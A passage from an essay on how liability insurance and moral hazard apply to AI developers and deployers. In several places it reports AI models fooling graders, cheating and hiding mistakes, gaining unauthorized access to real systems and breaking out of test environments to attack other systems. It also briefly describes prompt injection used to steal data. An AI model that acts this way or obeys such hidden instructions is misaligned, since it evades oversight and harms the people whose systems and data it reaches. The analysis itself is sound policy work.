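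By that measure, several of these policies leave customers with about the same large losses as first-loss cover would. CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. It attributes the shortage of cover to missing data and insurers' inability to see how customers use AI, and doesn't suggest that insurers chose low limits to keep customers careful.

The buyers are mostly deployers, or companies that build a product for one purpose. ElevenLabs is a developer, since it trains its own voice models, but it is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. AXA XL's addition is also for companies with their own generative models, not those that only use a service like ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a model more easily when the customer controls it. That would favor developers as customers, but the amounts of cover on offer are very small compared with the claims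 the largest developers face.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with the help of the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers as a whole did not yet have enough capacity, meaning capital they are willing to put at risk, for companies that provide models.

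Kalinich explained that one mistake by a model provider could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, so an insurer that covered many of those businesses would be much like New York's mortgage guaranty companies when property prices fell.

Anthropic has already had a loss larger than OpenAI's reported cover. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, though EconoFact says it is unclear how much. Anthropic made the first payment, of $450 million, in August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That payment alone was 50% more than OpenAI's reported cover.

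The settlement shows how large a developer's retained loss can be, but it isn't much of a guide to losses from accidents, because it arose from how Anthropic's staff collected training data and not from anything a model did. It covers only past conduct, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes.

Both companies have reportedly looked into setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside for claims and pass some of the risk to reinsurers. The owner still bears any losses the captive doesn't pass on, so a developer with a $1 billion captive and no reinsurance has the same reason to prevent accidents as a developer with no insurance.

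In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its insurance to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warns in the filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warns that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

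The statement matches what Aon, whose business is finding cover for companies like these, had said a year earlier. It isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned.

### Caps and indemnities

A developer can also limit its losses by contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and lost data. If a customer had paid $200,000 in fees and one of Claude's mistakes cost it $5 million, Anthropic would owe at most $200,000. If PocketOS had bought Claude directly on these terms, it would have been unlikely to recover anything from Anthropic for its deleted database. OpenAI's business terms have the same 12-month cap.

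The 12-month cap does not apply to intellectual property claims. If somebody sues a customer claiming that its paid use of Claude, or the text Claude wrote for it, infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment. This promise to bear another party's loss is called an indemnity. If a publisher won $5 million from the same customer, Anthropic would pay all of it. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors about uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). OpenAI's *Service Terms* similarly indemnify its enterprise customers for the output of its models, and Google and Microsoft also indemnify customers against such claims.

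For copyright, the developer acts as the customer's insurer, with no deductible and no limit, so the customer has less reason to check whether a text infringes. Anthropic won't pay if the customer knew or should have known that its use was infringing, or if the claim arises from changes the customer made to the output. It also controls the defense, which makes sense because it pays the whole judgment. But a court ruling against one model's training data could lead to claims against thousands of customers at once, and all of those claims would go to the same developer.

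For nearly everything else, the caps shift losses from the developer to the deployer. Weil and Arnold see no great problem with companies dividing liability among themselves by contract, provided they know enough about the risk to bargain over it. But many deployers have little bargaining power. CSIS reports that even large ones accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from.

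A contract can't reduce what a developer owes to people who never signed it. If an agent injures a stranger, the stranger can sue the developer, the deployer or both for the full harm, and the 12-month cap is no defense. The caps might not hold even between the parties to the contract. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic told investors the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do.

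### Who retains the loss?

The results below show how the reported limits would divide claims of different sizes. They assume that the policy covers the claim, there is no deductible and earlier claims have not used up the limit. The developer has the $300 million limit reported for OpenAI, and the deployer has the $50 million limit that AIUC offers.

| Claim | Deployer with $50 million limit retains | Developer with $300 million limit retains |
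|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | $50 million (50%) | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $1.45 billion (97%) | $1.2 billion (80%) |
| $10 billion | $9.95 billion (99.5%) | $9.7 billion (97%) |

With $300 million of cover, the developer's insurer would pay 20 percent of a claim the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. MGIC usually took the same share in the 1960s, but the match is a coincidence. MGIC's maximum payment rose with the size of the loan, while the developer's cover is fixed and would meet only 3 percent of a $10 billion claim.

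A limit this small only slightly weakens a rich developer's incentives. In the earlier example, the measure that halved the chance of each loss saved an uninsured developer $85 million a year. With $300 million of first-loss cover and a fixed premium, it would still save the developer $73.5 million a year.

The largest developers can also pay large claims themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) estimates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a $10 billion judgment. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so other creditors might have claims on the money it has on hand by the time a court awarded damages. A small deployer whose insurer has excluded AI must pay for every loss from the first dollar. That should make it very careful, but one large claim would bankrupt it and leave the victim to bear the rest.

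Developers already bear much of the tail risk, as they would under a first-loss design, but only because they can't buy enough cover. Anthropic tells investors that its lack of cover is a risk, and presumably would buy more if it could. Coverage limits may well rise. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and very low limits, and took about twenty years to become a standard product with several billion dollars in annual US premiums. If AI insurance grows similarly, insurers will take on more of the losses that developers now bear, unless the contract or the law prevents it.

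## How does moral hazard change when the insured controls the model?

A mortgage insurer covers a loan that hardly changes. The lender makes most of the decisions that affect the risk when it chooses the borrower and sets the terms. An AI liability policy covers whatever the developer does while the policy lasts. During a one-year policy, the developer can retrain the model, loosen its safeguards, cut its price and offer it to millions more people, so the insurer may end up covering a different product from the one it set the premium for.

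Anthropic made many such changes in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company undid three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its graders. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which a model practices, for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After security incidents in July, it paused its riskier training for several weeks, then resumed most of it. These changes probably made accidents less likely, but a developer is just as free to relax its precautions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its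 public models this year.

| | Mortgage lender | AI developer | AI deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | Borrower, appraisal, loan terms | Training, safeguards, price, release dates, who gets access | Model, tasks, permissions, human oversight |
| When it chooses | Mostly before making the loan | Throughout the policy | Throughout the policy, often by changing a setting |
| What the insurer can see | A file on each loan | Published reports, and whatever else the developer discloses | Settings and logs, if the deployer shares them |
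| What else drives losses | Borrowers' incomes, house prices | Misuse, customers' choices, unexpected model behavior | The developer's updates, misuse, staff using AI without approval |

The lender's file is valuable because it still describes the original decision when the loan fails years later. The insurer can compare the income in the file with the borrower's pay records and judge whether the lender did its job. Mortgage insurers often checked too late, but they had records to check. To judge an AI developer the same way, an insurer would need to know which version of the model was running on the day of the accident and which safeguards were on. CSIS reports that insurers can't currently see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models, or whether the controls customers describe exist.

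### Dropping a safeguard

Suppose a developer's model has a safeguard that makes it refuse certain risky requests. The safeguard costs the developer $40 million a year in profit, because some customers leave for less cautious rivals, and it prevents an average of $50 million a year in ordinary claims. An uninsured developer keeps the safeguard because doing so leaves it $10 million a year better off.

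Now suppose the developer has first-loss cover with a limit high enough to pay all of these claims, and the insurer has set the year's premium assuming the safeguard will stay. The developer can then drop the safeguard and gain $40 million, while the insurer pays another $50 million in claims. If the developer instead had a deductible large enough to include these claims, it would pay the $50 million itself, so it would keep the safeguard.

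First-loss cover would also give the developer reason to keep the safeguard if it prevented major accidents as well as minor ones. With the $2 billion of cover in the earlier example, the developer retains $8 billion of a $10 billion claim. If the safeguard lowered the yearly chance of that claim by more than half a percentage point, it would save the developer more than $40 million a year in expected losses, enough for the developer to keep it. A check that stops an agent from deleting data might reduce the risk that much, since deletions can be small or enormous, but a filter that catches false statements about private individuals probably wouldn't.

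The insurer could respond by raising the premium during the year. The results below assume that the developer drops the safeguard on the first day and that the insurer raises the premium by $50 million a year, the full expected cost of the extra claims.

| How the premium responds | Developer's gain or loss | Insurer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed all year | +$40m | −$50m |
| It rises at once, and the safeguard stays off | −$10m | $0 |
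| It rises after six months, and the safeguard stays off | +$15m | −$25m |
| It rises after six months, and the developer then restores the safeguard | +$20m | −$25m |
| The insurer finds out after six months and charges for those months, and the developer then restores the safeguard | −$5m | $0 |

An immediate premium increase would solve the problem, but an insurer needs time to notice a change. If the increase applies only from the day the insurer notices, the developer can profit from removing the safeguard until then and restore it when the higher premium begins. Noticing sooner reduces this profit but doesn't eliminate it.

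Charging the developer retroactively for the months it went without the safeguard works better, provided the insurer usually finds out. The developer gains about $3.3 million for each such month and owes about $4.2 million if the insurer discovers it, so it loses money on average only if the chance of discovery is above about 80 percent.

Basing premiums on past claims may not remove the need for this monitoring. Parsons (2003), in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, considers such pricing the best way to control moral hazard, but finds it often impractical for long-tail risks, where claims arrive years after the conduct that caused them. By then, the company may have changed. With AI, the claims record could be out of date even when claims arrive quickly, because last year's claims may come from a model the developer has since replaced. That weakens the argument that the insurer should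 pay first because it can price ordinary claims accurately. The insurer could still learn something from the record about the developer's habits, such as how often it releases models before they are ready.

### More users and more autonomy

A developer can also raise the insurer's costs by doing more business, even if it keeps every safeguard. Suppose each new user brings the developer $3 a year in profit before claims and causes an average of $5 a year in claims. An uninsured developer wouldn't want these users. One with first-loss cover and a fixed premium could sign up 10 million of them and gain $30 million a year, while its insurer paid $50 million.

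Mortgage insurers avoid this problem by charging for each loan, so a lender that doubles its lending pays about twice as much. Munich Re's performance policy, aiSure, works similarly. According to Leung and colleagues, its premium rises with the volume of use and customers report regularly, which helps the insurer notice a growing cluster of failures.

Autonomy is harder to measure than the number of users. Someone who asks a model to summarize a letter and someone who lets an agent spend money overnight each count as one user. Counting the agent's actions wouldn't help much either, since correcting a typo and deleting a database could each be one action.

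Trout considers care harder for insurers to assess than activity, but the two overlap in AI agents. A developer that lets an agent act without asking for approval increases activity, because the agent gets more work done, but also reduces care by removing a precaution. A premium based on volume would reflect only the increase in activity.

The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that insured developers may release more capable or more autonomous models, and release them faster, but it offers no data. If the prediction is right, first-loss cover should make developers more willing to release an error-prone customer-service bot, because it pays for frequent small mistakes. It would do little to encourage the release of an agent whose rare failures cost billions.

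### After the harm begins

Insurance can also affect what a company does once an accident has started. Suppose an agent begins corrupting customers' records and causes $10 million of damage a day, for which the developer is liable. The agent earns the developer $4 million a day in profit. An uninsured developer would withdraw it immediately. With $200 million of first-loss cover, the developer would pay nothing for the first twenty days and earn $80 million by leaving the agent running. From day twenty-one it would lose $6 million a day, so it would withdraw the agent then.

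A $200 million deductible with cover above it would have the reverse effect. The developer would withdraw the agent on the first day, because it would have to pay the early claims itself. But if nobody noticed the problem until the damage had passed $200 million, the insurer would pay any further claims up to the policy's limit, and the developer would lose profit by withdrawing the agent. A deductible therefore gives a developer more reason than first-loss cover does to stop a disaster from becoming large, but less reason to end one that already is.

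Few developers would be this callous, and an insurer might refuse to pay for damage that a developer knowingly allowed to continue. Milder delays are more plausible. The memo on compulsory cover suggests an insured company may "monitor and message" for too long before it fixes or withdraws a product.

After an accident, the developer also holds most of the evidence, including logs of the model's actions that could prove it was careless. If the claim falls within the first layer, disclosing the logs would cost the developer little, so it has no strong financial reason to hide them. If the claim is for $10 billion, disclosing them could cost it $8 billion. Leaving the developer with large losses therefore gives it a reason both to prevent major accidents and to conceal evidence about them. An uninsured developer has an even stronger reason to conceal evidence, because it would pay the whole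 claim.

Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered. The office also asked whether these were the only incidents and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. An insurer handling a claim would need the same answers and would have to get many of them from Anthropic.

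The developer and the insurer may also disagree about whether to settle. A developer may face thousands of similar claims, so it may want to fight a $1 million case to avoid a precedent that could cost it billions. Under first-loss cover, the insurer would pay for that fight even if settling would be cheaper. But the insurer also pays all of any judgment below the limit, so it has a strong reason to defend the case well.

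### Claimants, courts and underwriters

Parsons calls all of this conduct by the insured "policyholder hazard". He argues that liability insurance also changes how claimants, lawmakers and insurers behave, and he counts these effects as moral hazard too. Economists usually use "moral hazard" only for the behavior of the insured.

Claimant hazard means that people may sue because a defendant is insured. A British official commission estimated in 1978 that 88 percent of personal injury claims were against insured defendants. Parsons warns that this doesn't prove cover attracted the claims, because the companies and drivers most likely to injure people are also the most likely to buy insurance. Better evidence comes from American "strike suits", in which investors buy a few shares in a failing company and sue its directors, expecting the directors' insurer to settle.

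A rich AI developer is worth suing with or without insurance, so a policy probably adds few claims. A policy matters more for a small deployer, because a company with $1 million in the bank is much more worth suing once it has a $50 million policy.

Some outsiders cause the loss themselves. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, examine this problem in several kinds of insurance, including kidnapping cover. With AI, someone might coax a company's chatbot into promising a large refund and then demand payment. If the insurer pays for every small claim, the company has less reason to make its chatbot resist such tricks.

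Jurisprudential hazard means that judges and legislators may extend liability because an insurer will pay. Parsons describes an English case from 1994 in which a judge ordered an 82-year-old man to compensate a young intruder he had shot, and answered the public's anger by noting that the man was insured. The memo suggests that courts could similarly require AI developers to test models before release, or to disprove that a model caused an injury. It also says that studies of juries have reached different conclusions about whether insurance affects awards. If courts extended liability this way, a developer with first-loss cover would have to pay most of the increase in large claims.

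Underwriting hazard is the temptation for insurers to lower their standards when claims are years away, as mortgage insurers did before 2008. A low limit caps an insurer's loss from one careless decision, but the insurer can repeat that mistake for hundreds of customers.

### What the developer knows

An underwriter usually knows less about a model than the company that built it does. Published safety reports reduce this gap, but they can omit important information and soon go out of date. Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. An insurer that relied on it to write a one-year policy in September would have been using information about two months old.

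The report also understated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

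METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR separately estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

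This doesn't show that Anthropic concealed a danger. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and faster research does not itself cause claims. But it does make an underwriter's information out of date sooner. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month-old report is as far behind as a year-old report used to be.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so as not to help other developers. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's researchers. An insurer could ask to see such evidence privately, as METR did, but couldn't easily get outside experts to confirm its judgment in public.

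Underwriters might also overlook models that a developer doesn't sell. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model that was somewhat more capable than its best released one and had not been through all of the company's pre-release tests. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing, so an insurer that asked only about commercial products could miss a serious risk.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a gap in its safeguards either. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February it had rated the risk from its models as very low, but it now rates the risk at that time as low. It also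 thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

An insurer that relied on the February rating would have been wrong for the same reason Anthropic was. Neither side knew about the fault, so this wasn't adverse selection, and asking the developer to disclose more wouldn't have helped. An insurer therefore has to charge something for faults that nobody has found.

### Known flaws

A developer that knows about a flaw may lose its cover for the harm the flaw causes. Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, because insurance is for accidents. Parsons explains that this exclusion is fairly easy to apply to a sudden event like an explosion, because the insurer can look at what the policyholder was doing just before it. When harm builds up gradually, the insurer must examine the policyholder's conduct, and especially its knowledge, over a long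 period.

AI developers write down much of what they know. Anthropic tentatively attributes the July incidents to two failings in its models. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both failings in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. If an injured company sued, Anthropic's insurer could cite those system cards to argue that Anthropic had expected the harm.

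That argument would be weak if Anthropic knew only that its models were sometimes reckless, but stronger if a developer knew how often a particular failure occurred. If tests show that an agent deletes the wrong files in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the developer releases it without a fix, the developer should expect about 10,000 wrongful deletions over 100 million tasks, although it can't know which customers will suffer them. The insurer could argue that the developer expected this harm. The developer could reply that a delivery company also expects its drivers to have some accidents, and its insurer still pays.

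If knowledge of any flaw were enough to exclude a loss, AI policies would cover almost nothing, because every developer knows that its models make mistakes. Developers also publish some of their models' worst behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had learned to cheat and hide their mistakes. *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (Insurance Business, 2026) connected this disclosure to the question of who pays when AI misbehaves.

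A narrower exclusion would reduce moral hazard. In the safeguard example, the insurer could refuse to pay if the developer's records showed that it expected another $50 million of claims and dropped the safeguard because insurance would cover them. The developer would then have to pay the $50 million itself, so it would have done better to keep the safeguard. But executives who know this may avoid writing down their reasons or running the test that would reveal the flaw.

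The exclusion can also hurt the people the developer has injured, because they lose access to the insurer's money. Parsons notes that where the law makes insurance compulsory, an insurer may have to pay even when it can prove that the insured was reckless.

### One flaw in every copy

A flaw in a popular model reaches every customer who uses that version. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and in most years it will pay between $40 million and $160 million. If all 1,000 deployers use the same model and the only risk is a flaw in that model, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

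Mortgage insurers faced a similar problem when house prices fell across the country, but they had some protection that AI insurers lack. Prices fell over several years and by different amounts in different cities, which gave insurers time to tighten their standards, though many were slow to do so. Borrowers' down payments also absorbed part of the fall. A faulty update to an AI model could reach customers everywhere within hours, and nothing comparable to a down payment would absorb the first losses. In 2024 a single update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted about 8.5 million Windows devices and, by one estimate, caused up to $1.5 billion in insured losses.

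The cause of the loss also differs. No single lender can make house prices fall across a country. Leung and colleagues point out that a change in one developer's model can be enough to cause a model failure, without an outside trigger such as a storm or a pandemic. The developer's carelessness can therefore cause thousands of losses at once, which makes correlated losses partly a moral hazard problem.

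First-loss cover would make this worse for the deployers' insurers. Suppose a flaw costs each of the 1,000 deployers $1 million. Their insurers would pay the entire $1 billion if every deployer had first-loss cover, but nothing if each had a $1 million deductible. The developer might owe each deployer no more than a year's fees, so it could cause the $1 billion loss and bear only a small part of it.

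A developer's own first-loss policy is safer for its insurer. If the policy has one limit for the whole year, the insurer can't lose more than that limit, however many people the model harms.

### What control makes possible

The control that creates these problems also lets a developer fix them. A lender can't take back a bad loan, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers can correct or withdraw every copy at once. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors were using its models without permission, it ended their access within 90 minutes, but the access had already been open for several weeks. A developer that publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

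An insured developer still has reasons to use this control. Parsons lists criminal penalties, damage to reputation and the costs that liability insurance doesn't cover. He cites a 1994 estimate from Britain's workplace safety regulator that a company paying £1 million a year for insurance against employee injuries probably faced a true cost of £8 million to £36 million.

In the safeguard example, the developer would keep the safeguard if dropping it led to more than $40 million a year in lost business and other uninsured costs. That threshold is 80 cents for every dollar of claims, far below the ratio in the British estimate. But the British estimate is for accidents at a company's workplace, which can stop production and injure staff. A developer whose model harms strangers may lose much less, particularly if the public never learns which model was responsible.

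A developer also doesn't choose everything its model does. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open in an outside company's test environment. Other people can also use a model to do harm. WDBO (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored groups misusing Claude. To the extent that such events are beyond the developer's control, making it pay for them exposes it to risk without making it more careful, just as a fall in house prices can cause losses for a careful lender.

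Even so, a developer can influence how often its models misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic did not choose the individual harmful actions, but its choice of training environments made them much more likely. A lender has no comparable influence over whether its borrowers lose their jobs.

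### When the insured is a deployer

A deployer can't retrain the model, so it has less power than a developer to change the risk. Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard in insuring deployers against a failure of the underlying model, because deployers don't control the company that provides it. But a deployer's own choices affect how much damage such a failure can do. For PocketOS, the car rental software company, one such choice was where to keep its backups.

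Leung and colleagues describe a risk that depends mainly on such choices. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, receive content from untrusted sources and send information outside the company. An attacker can then hide instructions in an email or web page that cause the agent to send out the data. Filters catch many attacks, but the only sure defense is to remove one of the three abilities. A deployer can do this without changing the model's weights, and can restore the ability during the policy period. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that seems to base its price on these choices.

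Suppose a deployer requires an employee to approve an agent's riskier actions. The delays cost $400,000 a year, and the approvals prevent $500,000 a year in claims from other people. With first-loss cover and a fixed premium, the deployer would gain by ending the approvals, just as the developer gained by dropping its safeguard. But an agent's mistakes often hurt the deployer too, as in PocketOS's outage, and liability insurance doesn't pay for the deployer's own losses. The deployer would keep the approvals if they also prevented more than $400,000 a year in its own losses.

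An insurer can check permissions more easily than it can judge a training method, because permissions are settings in the customer's own systems. But employees can change them in minutes, and some may use AI tools that their employer never approved. Leung and colleagues found no product that explicitly covers such use.

Small deployers have another reason to be careless. Parsons describes companies that ran toxic waste sites in America, owned little besides the land, took payment for years and dissolved before anyone detected a leak. A company could similarly sell a cheap, poorly supervised AI service and close before its customers discovered the damage. If its policy covered harm done while the policy was in force, the insurer might still have to pay, and the owners would keep their profits.

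A careful deployer can also become riskier without doing anything. If the developer updates the model and the new version acts more boldly, a claim becomes more likely even though the deployer's settings haven't changed. If the deployer's insurer has the right to raise the premium when the risk changes, it could then charge the deployer for a decision that the developer made and the deployer may not have noticed.

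## Can an insurer hold an AI company to safe conduct?

First-loss cover removes an AI company's financial reason to prevent ordinary harm. Without another reason to take care, the company can drop safeguards and take on risky users at its insurer's expense. The insurer therefore has good reason to step in. It can turn careless companies away, charge them more, or require precautions and check that companies take them.

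In the earlier example, the insurer of a developer with $2 billion of first-loss cover expects to pay $42 million a year. A safety measure that halves the chance of each loss would save the insurer $21 million a year, so while the premium stays fixed, the insurer would spend up to that much to persuade the developer to adopt it. With a $20 billion limit, the same measure would save the insurer $70 million a year. The lower limit keeps the developer worried about a major accident, but it also reduces the insurer's incentive to prevent one.

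### Insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, compare an insurer to a regulator, because both must estimate the chance of harm and decide which precautions are worth requiring. Trout summarizes their reasons for expecting insurers to do this. Once an insurer has sold a policy, any fall in claims is profit. Lower claims also allow lower premiums, which attract more customers. And a company's willingness to take precautions helps the insurer identify lower-risk customers. Car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

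Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) are more skeptical. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, they argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in their customers' safety. Suppose an insurer spends $6 million to help a customer cut its claims by $4 million a year. The insurer gains $2 million if the customer stays for two years at the same premium. But after one year, a rival that hasn't spent the $6 million can offer the now safer customer a lower price. Skeptics also point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or helped customers avoid lawsuits through superficial compliance and hiding information.

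The two sides even disagree about deductibles. Abraham and Schwarcz think a deductible is better described as an absence of insurance than as a way for insurers to control moral hazard. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior more than its size suggests. First-loss cover has no deductible, so its insurer has to rely on other tools.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout tries to identify when insurance reduces harm on balance. Trout is affiliated with AIUC, the startup that insures AI agents. AIUC would benefit if more AI companies bought cover, but it did not fund the research.

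The framework begins with how the company would behave without insurance. If it would already take the right amount of care, insurance can't improve its conduct and may worsen it. Insurance can help when the company would otherwise take too little care, perhaps because it couldn't pay for the harm, its founders are too optimistic, or it is racing its rivals. Trout finds that these problems are worst for rare disasters that hurt strangers. They matter less for small product failures, such as a chatbot that keeps quoting the wrong prices, because the company will lose customers even if nobody sues.

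Whether the insurer helps then depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers put more effort into a few large commercial customers than into many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) tend to prevent losses better than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for instance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the inspections. According to Trout and colleagues, differences in safety can change a nuclear premium by up to about 40 percent.

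Having only one insurer can also help, because no rivals can benefit from its safety research. But under a negligence rule, a sole insurer may not want the industry to become safer. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with its peers, so if one developer adopts a better safeguard, the insurer's other customers may look negligent for not having it. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring the worst companies up to the industry's standard but to have less interest in raising that standard, a problem that strict liability would remove.

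First-loss cover fits this framework awkwardly. It pays in full for ordinary harm, where Trout thinks insurance can help least, but pays for only a small part of a disaster, where Trout thinks it can help most. With a limit of $25 million, the insurer might not investigate much. Insurers often enter a new market by selling a little cover and waiting to see what claims arrive. A $2 billion limit would be too large for that approach, yet it would still leave the developer with most of a $10 billion loss. If first-loss cover is to come with serious supervision, its limit probably needs to be large enough to matter to the insurer but small enough to leave the developer with most of the cost of a disaster.

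### Drivers and fuel tanks

Research on drivers supports both sides. According to Trout, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence of moral hazard in their study of car insurance, liability laws and traffic deaths. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and became 30 percent safer after agreeing to monitoring.

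Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of having insurance, while Jin and Vasserman measured the effect of monitoring people who already have it. Together, the studies suggest that insurance makes people less careful and that monitoring can restore some of that care, but they don't show which effect is larger. The 30 percent improvement also comes from people who volunteered to be monitored. A company that accepts monitoring only because it needs a policy might improve less, or put its effort into looking safe.

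Other research has found no conclusive difference in accident rates between American states where injured drivers claim on their own insurance, whoever was at fault, and states where they sue the driver responsible. Trout infers that insurers control moral hazard about equally well whether they cover a customer's own losses or harm to others. That would support adapting mortgage insurance to AI liability, but the inference may not apply to AI companies, because drivers can be hurt in the crashes they cause, whereas an AI company can cause an accident that hurts only other people.

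The evidence that insurance reduces pollution is stronger for severe accidents than for frequent, minor ones. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) examined whether private insurance, with premiums based on risk, reduces leaks from underground fuel tanks. Trout cites their work among several studies in which insurance reduced severe pollution on balance. Some states instead used a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks. A fund that charges everyone the same rate gives the owner of a rusting tank no reason to replace it, while an insurer can charge that owner more. For frequent, minor pollution, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that insurance increased harm, and Shi and colleagues (2023), who studied compulsory-style pollution cover in China, found at best a weak improvement.

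Fuel tanks are also much easier to inspect than AI models. A tank stays where it is, and an insurer can ask how old it is and what it is made of. An AI insurer could charge by risk in the same way only if it knew which features of a system predict claims.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, since it also covers complicated software that changes quickly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk in more than two decades.

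Insurers usually assessed a company's security with a long questionnaire. They might ask whether the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but they often didn't learn how well the company had set it up. Because insurers couldn't measure security, they based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spent money on better security often paid the same premium as before. Some insurers knew of more accurate tests but kept using questionnaires to avoid annoying customers.

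Insurers also had trouble learning from claims because their lawyers sometimes kept findings off the record. Insurers didn't always know which safeguards had been in place, so they couldn't tell which ones worked. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Trout and colleagues accept much of this history but think the best cyber insurers did better. They compare loss ratios, which measure claims and defense costs as a share of premiums. The gap between the 25% of large insurers with the lowest ratios and the 25% with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They take this as a sign that careful selection and supervision helped when attacks increased.

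This is weak evidence that insurers made anyone safer. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more, choosing safer customers or covering less. The comparison also sorts insurers by their results, so luck alone would produce a gap between them, and that gap would widen in a year with more large claims. The same report cites a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250 percent across the economy. But the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful already.

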